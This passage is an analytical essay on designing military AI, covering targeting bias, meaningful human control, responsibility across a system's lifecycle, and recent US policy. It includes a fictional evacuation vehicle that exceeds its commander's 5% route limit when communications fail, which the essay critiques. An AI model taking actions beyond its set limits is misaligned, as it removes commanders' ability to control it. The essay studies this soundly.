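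In the other form, the software fails to detect civilians. A system trained on few images of wheelchair users may overlook them when it estimates who is near a target. One that counts people by their phone signals may miss a poor neighbourhood with few phones. A commander who relies on the estimate could then approve a strike, or choose a larger weapon, believing the area is nearly empty. Old data makes this worse, because a dataset that was representative before a war may not remain so. According to SIPRI, the proportion of people with disabilities may rise from around 16% in peacetime to as much as 30% during a conflict.

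An indicator that looks reasonable, such as prepaid phone use, can concentrate errors on one group. Suppose a district has 10,000 adults, none of them fighters, and 1,000 are migrant workers. If 60% of the migrant workers and 5% of the others use prepaid phones, the indicator flags 600 migrant workers and 450 other residents. Migrant workers are a tenth of the adults but account for 57% of the false alarms. A real system would combine several indicators, which should reduce false alarms but would not necessarily spread them more evenly.

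SIPRI based its report on a literature review, five interviews and a workshop at which 15 experts discussed hypothetical systems. This is good evidence of how bias could cause harm and which groups a tester should look for, but not of how often fielded systems make biased errors. Acheson (2025), in *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI*, goes further and argues that AI amplifies human bias as well as reproducing it. This is plausible where one flawed rule replaces the separate judgements of many analysts, but proving it for a particular system would require comparing its errors with the analysts'.

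### Testing errors by group

SIPRI suggests that legal reviews of weapons could include tests for discriminatory outputs across demographic groups. These are needed because an overall score can hide a serious failure. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a ministry requires software to detect at least 90% of the 1,000 civilians in a set of test images, 50 of whom use wheelchairs. The software finds 912 of the 950 other people, or 96%, but only 30 of the wheelchair users, or 60%. Its overall score is 94.2%, so it passes. If it had missed every wheelchair user, it would have scored 91.2% and still passed.

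The obvious remedy is a separate threshold for each group, but this requires larger samples. With 50 wheelchair users in the test, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 74%. Testers should also look at combinations, such as elderly women in wheelchairs, but these narrower categories soon contain very few images. A project has to decide in advance which groups matter most where it will use the system, and this requires someone who knows the place.

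Collecting better data can also reduce civilians' privacy. The ICRC recommends data broken down by sex, age and disability where feasible, along with information on how civilians move and behave, and an armed force may have to watch the population more closely to collect it. SIPRI acknowledges this conflict but does not resolve it. A community could reasonably object to supplying data that makes a surveillance tool fairer, since the tool would also become better at following its members. Developers could collect less data from the population by staging scenes with volunteers, although volunteers may not behave like frightened people in a war.

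Many military systems build on foundation models, large general-purpose models that private companies train before anyone knows where a force will use them. A supplier's tests might therefore include wheelchair users but not local dress or funeral customs. The force that deploys the system would have to add those cases.

### Consulting people through others

Consulting the people a future strike could harm is usually impossible. They may live in enemy territory, nobody may know who they are, and contact with a foreign military could put them in danger. The main alternative is consultation by proxy, in which someone else speaks to their interests. Owuamanam (2026), in *The machines must not choose who dies*, writes that voices from the Global South are often discussed but barely listened to, and a poorly chosen proxy would continue that pattern.

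Specialists in civilian harm can explain how earlier strikes went wrong, though they know most about strikes that were investigated. Members of a diaspora may recognise a wedding procession that an engineer would take for a convoy, but some left long ago, and others support one side in the war. Humanitarian organisations meet affected people regularly, but their access depends on the trust of all parties, so they may have to refuse to help with a particular weapon. SIPRI recommends involving gender and cultural advisers when developers process data and design algorithms, and warns that diversity can be only for show if the advisers cannot change anything.

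It would help to give proxies a specific task. A team could show them every indicator the software uses and ask which innocent people would also match it. For prepaid phones, a good adviser would immediately name migrant workers. The team would then have to remove the indicator, add evidence that distinguishes those workers from the people the system is meant to find, or record why it had done neither. This task is far more useful than asking a panel whether it approves of the system, and a later reviewer can use the record to see whether the advice made any difference.

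Secrecy complicates even this. Boshuijzen-van Burken suggests discussing hypothetical systems, or holding separate meetings so that classified information does not pass between groups. Advisers can spot a bad assumption about wedding processions in a hypothetical case. To find faults in the real list of indicators, at least some of them need security clearance, and the people who know the place best may be the least likely to get it.

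### What these methods have changed

There is little evidence that defence projects have used these methods in full. In 2023, Boshuijzen-van Burken found no published account of a project that had applied all three steps of value-sensitive design (conceptual, empirical and technical) to an autonomous system, though she notes that practitioners may use the method without writing academic papers about it. The British training site's page on *Human Centricity* lists four case studies, on humanitarian assistance, recruitment, the remote monitoring of military divers, and human-machine teaming. None of their titles mentions choosing targets, where the principle is hardest to apply.

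The largest exercise comes from Australia. In *Autonomous military systems beyond human control*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, de Vries and colleagues (2024) asked 1,980 members of the public to improve two imaginary systems, a submarine that clears mines and a drone that drops bombs. Engineers, legal and ethical scholars and non-governmental organisations helped choose the systems and the possible features. The drone's features included human help with decisions, a geographical restriction, video recordings of bombings and an emergency communication system. Each feature had a price, and participants could afford at most about a quarter of the options, so they had to make trade-offs that an ordinary opinion survey would have let them avoid.

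A third of the participants opposed autonomous military systems when asked directly, yet they chose different combinations of features, with varying degrees of human control. Participants also cared about reliability, whether someone could verify what the system had done, and whether it could be recovered. The results suggest that a public consultation can produce more specific requirements than "keep a human in control". But the participants were a sample of the country that would own the drone, not of the people it might bomb. The systems were also imaginary, so the exercise shows what participants would have changed but doesn't show that a defence project changed anything.

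Electric cars are so quiet that pedestrians may not hear them coming, so governments required artificial engine sounds. Boshuijzen-van Burken suggests that this civilian example could count as value-sensitive design, since it protects people whom the cars' designers had overlooked. The pedestrians' own governments could pass a law to protect them, but civilians in another country cannot usually rely on the government that buys a weapon to do the same.

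### Can a weapon put its targets first?

An obvious objection is that weapons are built to harm certain people. The crew of an armoured vehicle want an incoming drone to miss, so a designer who gave their interests priority would have to build a drone that missed. If giving priority to affected people means that nobody should be harmed, it rules out building any weapon.

Supporters can reply that most of the people a weapon might harm are not lawful targets. International humanitarian law, which applies in armed conflict, already protects civilians, medical staff, the wounded and those who surrender. It prohibits attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm compared with the military advantage, and it requires constant care to spare civilians. Negligently failing to take reasonable precautions may break the law even if nobody intended the harm. Bruun and Bo therefore argue that reducing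 bias may be a legal obligation. On this reading, giving priority to protected people helps the weapon serve its only lawful purpose.

Participants in a SIPRI workshop considered a loitering munition, a weapon that circles while searching for a target, designed not to attack a person with both arms raised. Several pointed out that people surrender differently in different cultures. Training data also contains few examples of surrender, because it is rarer than other behaviour in war. The participants broadly agreed that a weapon that could not recognise local forms of surrender could not lawfully be used to attack people. A designer who started by considering how soldiers surrender would discover this problem long before a legal review.

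Still, the law leaves much open. Experts disagree about how specific a target profile has to be, and some think commanders have broad discretion. The law clearly prohibits discrimination in the treatment of prisoners, but it is uncertain whether the same rule applies to targeting. Two designs might therefore both be lawful even if one misses more fighters and the other endangers more civilians. Giving priority to civilians would favour the first. A commander could answer that the missed fighters will kill friendly troops, who are also among the people the system affects.

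Legal protection also depends on recognising who is entitled to it. Where fighters wear no uniform, the software helps determine who looks like a civilian. A civilian it wrongly flags as a fighter still has the full protection of the law, but this will not help him unless somebody doubts the flag.

The reply is least detailed on lawful targets who have not surrendered. JSP 936 counts them among the people affected, but it separates "harmful effects" from a weapon's intended military effects and does not explain how much an enemy soldier's life should count in the assessment. SIPRI does not examine cases in which software fails to detect lawful targets, because it considers that such cases pose no humanitarian risk. Yet if a weapon recognises only male fighters, they bear all the danger while female fighters are spared, and there is no obvious legal objection.

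The ICRC goes further than existing law by seeking a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly, including soldiers. Larson (2026), in *World must rein in autonomous weapons*, reported that it joined the United Nations in a new appeal for regulation in August 2026. But the ICRC's proposed rules would still allow autonomous weapons to attack objects that are military by nature, including armoured vehicles with crews inside, within strict limits on place, time and scale.

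## The case for designing so that a person stays in control and responsible

Some philosophers, engineers and officers would object to a weapon that attacked targets nobody had chosen, even if it were easy to use and never harmed a civilian. They want designers to keep a person in control who understands the situation, chooses what to do and can answer for the result, which includes explaining the decision and sometimes compensating the people it harmed. GC REAIM argues that the law of armed conflict requires people to apply moral reasoning to each case in context, and that nobody can transfer that duty, or the blame for neglecting it, to a machine.

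People who hold this position fear a "responsibility gap", which *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible. In an invented example, an uncrewed boat guards a naval harbour and fires on craft that its software classifies as attackers, unless an operator stops it within eight seconds. One night it sinks a fishing boat and kills the crew. The operator trusted the classification, and the harbour commander trusted the test report. The testers had tested what the contract specified, and nobody had told the developers that local crews fish without lights. Everyone behaved more or less reasonably, so it is hard to say who should answer for the deaths.

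### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where people found it easier to agree that they wanted such control than to say what made it meaningful. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two necessary conditions for it, adapted from Fischer and Ravizza's theory of free will and moral responsibility. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues restate the conditions in *Meaningful human control* (2021) and try to turn them into properties that engineers can build. Van den Hoven was one of these colleagues and later a member of GC REAIM, which may explain why the commission's recommendations resemble their work.

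The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare this to the mercury in a thermometer, which responds to temperature but not humidity. In the harbour, the reason for firing on a craft is that its crew is attacking. If the software fires on anything that approaches at more than 30 knots, it tracks speed instead. The difference may go unnoticed for months, until a lifeboat returns at that speed and the software fires on it.

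The tracing condition requires that the system's behaviour and effects can be traced to a proper moral and technical understanding held by at least one person who designs or interacts with it. A harbour commander meets this condition if they know that the software judges boats by their speed and that lifeboats use the channel. If they switch it on anyway, they are to blame for what follows. A commander who wrongly believes that the software recognises weapons does not meet the condition.

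A system can satisfy either the tracing or the tracking condition and fail the other. Sailors understand that a simple contact mine cannot tell a warship from a ferry, so its effects are easy to trace, but it tracks almost nothing that matters. A machine-learning classifier, by contrast, might reliably spare ferries without anyone being able to explain why.

Neither tracking nor tracing requires a person to approve each attack. The operator with eight seconds to object does little to satisfy either condition, while a system that nobody is watching could in principle satisfy both. The account therefore suits armed forces that want autonomous systems, but it also raises the worry that nobody will be in charge when the weapon fires.

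The account also leaves open whose reasons count. The admiral, the harbour pilot and the fishing crew would disagree about when the boat should hold its fire. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. They illustrate their properties with automated cars and hiring software, where the people affected, unlike a military adversary, are not trying to deceive the system.

Two of their properties are particularly useful for weapons. One is that people should have authority only over tasks they are able to perform, and responsibility only for tasks they have authority over. The harbour operator has the authority to stop the shot, but with eight seconds and a dark screen he hardly has the ability. Blaming him would make him a "scapegoat" for faults in the system's design, to use the term from *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen,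 van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023). The usual term is a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact.

The other property concerns links between people's decisions and the system's actions. Anyone who makes a morally important decision about the system should know at the time that they are responsible for it, and investigators should be able to trace any outcome back to the decisions that led to it. This requires records of decisions about design and policy as well as use. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say this property may demand more than the original tracing condition did.

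Van Diggelen and colleagues, who work at the Dutch research organisation TNO, use a simpler and in some ways stricter definition. People must make all moral decisions, meaning any that affect human values such as life, privacy or safety. Machines may carry out such decisions but not make them. A guided torpedo only carries out a decision that someone made at launch. The definition is harder to apply to a naval mine that waits for the sound of a particular kind of ship, or to an uncrewed vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat. They leave it to experts to judge where the boundary lies. The harbour boat would probably count as making a moral decision, because its software interprets what "attacker" means.

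### Responsibility by design

GC REAIM's version of the position is "responsibility by design". Developers and armed forces should build legal and ethical compliance into a system from the earliest stage, and into the institutions that use it. The commission sets out three guiding principles:

- Military AI must comply with international law and follow widely shared ethical principles, so as to preserve life and peace.
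- Its makers and users must follow structured processes for design, development and testing throughout the lifecycle, in order to safeguard human agency, responsibility and accountability.
- Institutions must support the people involved, through training and suitable design, so that they can exercise informed agency.

Under the principle on structured processes, engineers must ensure that ultimate responsibility for all critical decisions stays with "human operators". The wording is unfortunate if "operator" means the person at the screen, who in the harbour case has the least influence over the result. In its detailed recommendations, however, the commission spreads duties among officials, developers and commanders, and warns against leaving risks to end users who may have little capacity to fix systemic flaws.

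IEEE SA's *A Framework for Human Decision-Making* (2024), the white paper behind the nine lifecycle stages, aims to help people determine who is responsible at each point. GC REAIM adopts five activities that organisations should continue through all the stages: evaluating legal, ethical and policy requirements; documenting responsibilities and passing on knowledge; training people and fitting the system to them; testing, monitoring and maintaining the system; and assessing its risks.

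The table applies the stages to the harbour boat. The decisions and the people who make them are invented, but each decision follows from the work the framework assigns to its stage.

| Stage | Who might decide | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Before development | Ministers and senior officers | Whether the boat can fire at all, or only warn and follow |
| Research and development | Developers and legal advisers | What counts as an attack, and which local craft the training data must include |
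| Procurement and acquisition | Purchasing officials | Whether the supplier's evidence is good enough, and whether the navy gets the logs |
| Testing, evaluation, verification and validation | Testers | How many false alarms are too many, and whether the boat is fit for use at night |
| Education, training and human-system integration | Training staff | What commanders and operators must understand before they may use it |
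| Political and strategic considerations | Ministers and top commanders | Whether to risk sinking a neutral vessel in the present crisis |
| Operational command and control | Harbour commander | Where and when the boat may fire, and what it does if it loses its link |
| Tactical employment | Operator | Whether to stop this shot or switch the boat off |
| Review, reuse or retirement | Senior officers and engineers | Whether to keep, change or withdraw it after a near miss |

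By the time the operator sees the fishing boat, other people have already decided most of what can happen. If ministers had chosen a boat that could only warn and follow, the fishing crew would have survived any mistake by the operator. Nor can the operator add unlit boats to the training data at that point. In its *Submission of the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence* to the UN Secretary-General, GC REAIM reasons that autonomy by definition reduces or removes the human role in operation, so preserving responsibility may require a focus on earlier decisions.

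Early decisions help establish who is responsible only if people can find them later. GC REAIM wants a formal map of who is responsible for what, which should also prevent "the diffusion of responsibility". It wants a record of commanders' intentions for the system, and audit trails that cover the points at which people could intervene, the model's settings, the training data, software patches and outputs. Armed forces should set procedures for the system to alert operators when it meets an unexpected situation that may threaten the lives of protected people. With these records, an investigator in the harbour boat case could discover that the developers had no pictures of unlit boats, and identify who accepted the boat without them.

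GC REAIM lists four techniques for building these ideas into a system.

### Team design patterns

A team design pattern is a reusable plan for dividing work between people and machines, including when a task passes from one to the other. Van Diggelen and colleagues draw the patterns as simple diagrams, with moral tasks in a different colour from other tasks, so that a design team can quickly see whether a machine has been given a moral task. *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025) proposes also using such patterns to modernise the procedures of headquarters staff.

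The main example is a drone that surveys an area at low altitude and encounters civilians. Flying low allows a thorough inspection, but flying higher protects the civilians' privacy. In one design pattern, a person watches the video and takes over when civilians appear. In another, a person sets a rule before the flight that the drone must stay high over civilians, and the drone follows it. Designers can also combine the two, so that someone sets the rule in advance and a person confirms or changes the decision at the last moment.

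People who decide in advance have time to think, but they know less about the situation than they would on the spot, when they may have all the information but only seconds to use it. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making as many moral decisions as possible beforehand and keeping real-time control for late adjustments.

Patterns can fail at the handover, because someone who has been watching an uneventful video, or several videos at once, may need more time to understand the situation than they have. A rule set in advance avoids the handover, but the drone then has to recognise civilians by itself. If it mistakes a farmer for a fighter, it will break the rule without anyone noticing. Van Diggelen and colleagues say that patterns support meaningful human control but do not guarantee it.

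The available evidence is thin. Van Diggelen and colleagues invited eight soldiers to walk on a treadmill through a virtual town after an explosion, where teams of three soldiers and five unarmed, dog-shaped robots searched for victims or gathered intelligence. Several participants said that control was important but should not mean approving many of the robots' activities. They also felt less in control when they could not tell what an out-of-sight robot was doing. This feedback is useful early in design, but the trial did not test whether any design pattern works, because the researchers had not yet committed to one. Soldiers can also feel in control without being in control. For later trials, the researchers also suggest measuring whether people had the expertise, time and awareness to decide well, and asking them afterwards whether the team's decisions were ethically appropriate.

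### A moral operational design domain

Makers of automated cars specify an "operational design domain", the roads, weather and other conditions in which the automation is meant to work. The human driver is responsible outside those conditions. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues extend the idea to a moral domain, which covers where a system ought to operate as well as where it can. Engineers then keep the system inside that domain. They can borrow from geofencing, which keeps a drone within set coordinates, and from flight software that stops a pilot from taking an aircraft beyond its limits.

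One example is Goalkeeper, a naval gun system that can fire autonomously at incoming missiles. Van Diggelen and colleagues report that crews use the autonomous mode only in open waters against high-speed missiles, where the targets are clearly identifiable and falling debris does less harm. The same gun with the same software would be outside its moral domain in a busy harbour. A very harmful and unpredictable system may have no moral domain at all, which amounts to a ban.

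The technique works best when software can measure the boundary. A drone can check its coordinates, but it cannot easily check whether a civilian is sheltering in a cellar. GC REAIM is too optimistic when it writes that predefined moral limits ensure predictable behaviour. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expect the boundaries to remain unclear, because people disagree about morals and many of the relevant considerations are hard to measure. They want people, not the AI, to decide when to depart from the limits. This is sensible, but the technique then still depends on someone who is present, informed and free to decide.

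### Signals that let operators contest an output

People who have to rely on a system's output to make important decisions often have no independent way to check it. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp propose supplying them with "defeaters", pieces of information that give the user a reason to doubt a particular output. An undercutting defeater shows that the system is unreliable in this case. A rebutting defeater is independent evidence that the output is wrong. Designers look for the ways the system can go wrong and build a signal for each.

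Suppose a targeting tool labels a lorry as a rocket launcher. An undercutting signal might be a warning that the picture was taken at dusk through dust, conditions in which the tool often confuses the two. The label may still be correct, but the officer should stop relying on it and needs a better picture. A rebutting signal might be a patrol report that the lorry was delivering drilling equipment an hour ago. This is a reason to think the label is false, so the officer should probably remove the lorry from the list.

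Designers can build warnings only for failures they have thought of. If nobody knows that the tool mistakes drilling rigs for launchers, no warning will appear, and officers may come to treat the absence of a warning as confirmation. Evidence that seems independent may also come from a single source, as when two reports rely on the same informant. An enemy who discovered what triggers the warnings could set them off constantly until officers ignored them. A warning helps only an officer with the time and authority to act on it. GC REAIM recommends contestability "when operationally viable", a qualification that could exclude the fastest engagements.

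### Flagging hard choices

Some decisions are difficult even when the facts are clear. A planning tool might compare two ways to destroy a bridge, one that puts friendly troops at greater risk and one that would probably cut off a town's water. GC REAIM takes a technique from the philosopher Ruth Chang in which the system identifies such "hard choices", where no option is clearly better, and passes them to a person instead of calculating an answer.

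The weak point is that the software must recognise when neither option is clearly better. To do this, it needs a way to compare them, and somebody has to decide what it compares and how small a difference counts as a close call. If the developers left out the water supply, the choice looks easy and the software doesn't flag it. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe a similar pattern, in which the machine recognises that a situation is morally sensitive and a person makes the decision. They call this a light form of moral agency and note that the technology for artificial moral agents is still at an early stage.

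Even a tool that recognises hard cases fairly well could create a lot of unnecessary work. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tool handles 1,000 cases, of which 20 are hard. If it flags 80% of the hard cases and 10% of the others, commanders receive 114 flags, only 16 of them justified, and are not alerted to four hard cases. Reducing the false flags would probably mean missing more hard cases.

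### Meaningful human command

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, think that control is the wrong requirement. They describe control as a relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system's actions and can intervene. An enemy can jam the communications link this requires, and constant supervision removes much of the benefit of autonomy. The UN talks on autonomous weapons have also moved to a different phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

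The alternative comes from mission command, a philosophy of Prussian origin that NATO and many Western armies say they follow. Commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and why, set limits and leave the method to them. In *Meaningful Human Command*, the subordinate may be a machine. It receives the commander's intent (the purpose, method and desired end state) and rules about which decisions it may make alone and which it must report.

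Hepworth and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional evacuation. A soldier needs surgery, but aircraft cannot reach him because of the threat from the ground. The commander turns to an uncrewed vehicle, which offers three routes with different balances of speed and concealment. The commander chooses the middle one and orders the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If a change of route would lengthen the journey by more than 5%, the vehicle must "notify me with a recommendation". On the way, it slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2–3%, within the limit. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the best detour would add 7%. The vehicle sends a message, which fails because it is in a communications dead zone, and takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

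Some of the disagreement with the philosophers is about words. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven never required constant supervision, so a vehicle that acted on a well-understood intent might satisfy both tracking and tracing. But Hepworth and colleagues also differ in substance, because they judge whether human involvement is meaningful by outcomes instead of single actions. They rely on the controls and norms of a whole team and place accountability with the military unit, whereas the tracing condition requires at least one person who understands the system. They also let the machine relax some of its instructions when circumstances change and pass parts of its mission to other machines.

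The order in the story told the vehicle to notify the commander but did not say whether it had to wait for a reply. Hepworth and colleagues treat the 5% as a limit that the vehicle exceeded to serve the wider mission, but a lawyer could read it as a duty to report, which the vehicle tried to perform. Shared training and experience would help to settle the meaning if the subordinate were human, but for a machine someone has to settle it during design, and the commander has to know what was decided before giving the order.

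A late ambulance is also a mild test case. An armed vehicle that lost contact might have one limit on travel time and another on firing near a clinic, and software that could relax both to complete the mission would be extremely dangerous. Hepworth and colleagues do call for legal and ethical guardrails. A workable design would have to specify which limits the software may relax and which it may not, and test that the software follows this distinction when it loses contact. Devitt, who introduced the term "meaningful human command" in 2023, had proposed something closer to this. Her directives, modelled on the instructions that patients leave for their doctors, set out bounded actions that a system may take across a range of scenarios.

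The story is fiction and its capable vehicle does not exist, so it cannot confirm the judgement of Hepworth and colleagues that five of the six main principles of mission command apply to machines. The exception is mutual trust, because a vehicle cannot trust its commander, even if the commander has confidence in it. The analogy also has a legal limit. Commanders can be liable for crimes by their subordinates that they should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. GC REAIM, which both Hepworth and Assaad advised, insists that this doctrine rests on relations between people and must not be applied to machines. A commander therefore cannot share the blame with a vehicle that disobeys.

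### Who is in charge when the weapon fires?

Spreading control over nine stages may leave nobody in charge when force is used. Van Diggelen and colleagues accept that military decisions have no single moral decision-maker, and they cite an analysis that identifies 24 stages, from the political decision to go to war to carrying out an attack. Ethicists call the resulting difficulty "the problem of many hands". The tracing condition does not remove it, because the one person who understands the system could be a designer who left the company years ago.

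Supporters can answer that armed forces have long used weapons that nobody controls after launch. GC REAIM notes that some operations without AI also lack human oversight, and that militaries manage this through traceable chains of responsibility. Hepworth and colleagues go further and argue that a chain of human decisions always leads to a system's deployment, so the responsibility gap is an illusion. But a chain of human decisions is not enough. In the harbour, people made every decision, and none of them knew enough to foresee what would happen.

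The comparison with older weapons holds only if little can change between the last human decision and the explosion. Suppose a commander confirms that no civilian is within 200 metres of a target and launches a drone from three kilometres away at 60 kilometres an hour. The flight takes three minutes, long enough for someone walking at five kilometres an hour to cover 250 metres. If the drone first circles for half an hour, that person could have come from two and a half kilometres away. The commander's decision, though sound when she made it, may no longer be sound when the drone strikes. According to the tracking condition, a drone that cannot respond to the new arrival is no longer under meaningful human control, however carefully people worked at the earlier stages.

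GC REAIM's firmest requirement for a human decision at a specific moment concerns nuclear weapons. It calls for a legally binding agreement to keep the authorisation of their use under human control. For other systems, the amount of oversight depends on the task. This flexibility is reasonable for a gun that shoots down missiles at sea, but it lets a ministry describe almost any arrangement as appropriate to its context.

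The law does not fully close the gap either. A state remains responsible for what its armed forces do with AI, but GC REAIM confirms that convicting an individual of a war crime still requires proof of that person's state of mind. If several people each knew only part of the danger, a court may be unable to convict any of them. Better records would show who knew what, but they would not ensure that any one person understood the whole danger before the attack.

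Lifecycle control therefore has to supplement a decision by someone who is present, and can replace it only where the situation can hardly change. Before each use, one named commander should know the system's main weaknesses, decide whether the conditions suit it and have the power to refuse. People at earlier stages need a similar power. GC REAIM calls for obligations to terminate projects, but these will have little effect unless its map of responsibilities also names who can invoke them. In the harbour case, the testers were well placed to prevent the deaths, but they would have needed the authority to withhold clearance for night use until somebody had tested the boat against unlit craft, even though the contract did not require this test.

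## Two opposite objections: the requirements cost too much, or they achieve too little

Each of the three positions so far would add work to a project, whether trials with operators, an impact assessment or a record of who decided what. Officials who want faster adoption believe that lawful orders, testing and command responsibility are enough, and that further design requirements lead to deaths by keeping useful equipment from soldiers. Campaigners for a treaty believe that no design can keep a person in real control of some weapons, so they want governments to ban those weapons.

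### The case for speed

The call for speed became US policy in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI. It orders national security agencies to remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced models widely available to their staff without delay. It also presents AI as a way to protect soldiers and, through more precise operations, civilians. It warns that rivals are deploying AI with little regard for human oversight.

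One objection is that a further requirement mostly repeats existing duties, but takes time to meet, and people die in the meantime. The law of war already forbids attacks on civilians, commanders answer for what their units do, and testers have to show that a weapon works. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new defence against drones would save ten soldiers a month. Six more months of trials would mean 60 more deaths, so the trials would be worthwhile only if they prevented more than 60 accidental deaths. This calculation is crude, but anyone who proposes a requirement ought to be able to attempt it.

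One objection is that the law should be the only limit on military AI. In January 2026 the US defence secretary told his department to make suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

The June memorandum contains some design requirements of its own. AI systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must draw up standard methods for testing them. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A strict reading would exclude a drone that completes its attack after losing its radio link, because nobody can monitor or correct it in the final seconds. An official could answer that the definition applies to the system over its whole life and not to every moment of a flight, and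 the memorandum does not specify which reading is correct.

It also makes commanders accountable, but mainly for duties to Americans. The accountability clause covers free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance, privacy and civil liberties. Civilians abroad who live near a target have to rely on the general requirement that AI systems operate within the law. Agencies must train their staff to use AI, but they need not involve operators in design or assess how the systems affect other people.

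Observers disagree about how much has changed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. Two former officials are less alarmed in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon's policy office for emerging capabilities, sees more continuity than change, because experts from both parties have long wanted people to remain responsible for military AI. Nguyen, formerly the chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, thinks the memorandum requires both speed and safeguards. But Horowitz questions whether anyone trusts the Trump White House to carry out such a policy.

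The planned Autonomous Warfare Command shows the same urgency. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) reports that it would become the twelfth US combatant command. It would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters, and its organisers want it operating by October 2027. Its approved mission, as quoted by Vincent, is to build cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers while "winning the cost exchange", or making the enemy spend more than the United States does. The mission statement does not mention human judgment. One of the command's first tasks, however, is to direct the armed services on careers in robotics, which could eventually give the forces more operators who know their systems well. The command needs legislation, but its organisers have written that the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not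 pass any.

### What became of the American rules

The June memorandum also cancelled President Biden's national security memorandum on AI "and associated guidance". That guidance included an October 2024 framework that banned some uses of AI, classed others as high-impact and set minimum practices for them, according to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy group. EPIC found nothing similar in the new memorandum. The White House ordered a replacement governance policy within 90 days, along with a classified annex, so the public may never see some of the rules now in force.

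DoD Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, covers autonomy in weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The weapons must also perform well under realistic conditions, and the people who use them must take appropriate care and follow the law of war. The White House ordered an update by 3 September 2026 and a review every year after that. No new version seems to have appeared by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public version.

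The directive does not clearly define "appropriate", so a tester cannot tell from the word when a weapon has failed. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks of autonomous weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls for a wider definition that would treat the software "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. This would extend the directive to tools that only recommend targets.

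The Senate Armed Services Committee has tried to give "appropriate" some content. As the Arms Control Association reports, the committee's draft of the annual defence bill, completed in June 2026, would require an autonomous weapon to have:

- supervision by human operators, who receive adequate monitoring data;
- a way to intervene or end the operation;
- a fail-safe that allows manual control;
- records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets.

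The draft would also create a repository of failures and near misses, and forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee's Republican majority accepted this text, most of which came from a Democratic bill. The draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, so the committee evidently considers speed and design requirements compatible. Some details need work. For instance, a manual fail-safe will not help an operator if the enemy has jammed the radio link.

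The committee relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to check these weapons against adversaries who adapt, yet the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The proposed cut also weakens the case for speed, because those who argue for speed count testing among the safeguards that make further requirements unnecessary.

Haste could also harm American forces. In a letter about the 90-day rewrite of the directive, Senator Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary how the new version would prevent friendly fire. He also warned that an adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded system to cause an accident, hoping that a host country would then restrict American bases or overflights.

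### Would a machine make fewer mistakes?

The best argument for autonomy is that soldiers get tired, frightened and angry, and machines do not. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, gives an example, although he draws a different conclusion from it. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight on a mountain ridge. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement, his machine-gun team confirmed it, and he authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded.

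Ramos accepts that software which combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he still wants a person to make the decision in close combat on the ground. Autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse a sensor. In a ruined street, a child crouching by the road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Soldiers try to infer the child's intent from context, whereas software, in his view, only compares the image with patterns it has learned. He does not expect more data or computing power to change this.

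His example does not prove this, because it shows a person's judgement failing despite good troops, air support and several sources that agreed. Testers could investigate whether software would do worse in a street, but AI is improving so quickly that they would have to keep repeating the test. The story better supports a point about responsibility. Ramos told his commander at once that the decision had been his, and no machine could have taken the blame in that way.

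Even if machines have a lower error rate, they may make more errors in total. Suppose, again with invented figures, that soldiers choose the wrong target in 5% of doubtful engagements and machines do so in 3%. Over 100 engagements, machines make three mistakes instead of five. But machines are cheap and do not need sleep, so a commander might order 1,000 engagements instead of 100, and the machines would make 30 mistakes. The extra attacks might be worth it militarily, but the people near the targets would be in more danger.

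Machines that run the same software also share its faults. A frightened soldier makes a mistake in one place, but a thousand drones could all misidentify the same kind of vehicle at the same time. An enemy who found the fault could exploit it until someone fixed the software.

Ramos would prefer a third option, a soldier with software that flags contradictions, which might do better than either a soldier or a machine alone. But this works only if the soldier still notices when the software is wrong.

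### The case for prohibition

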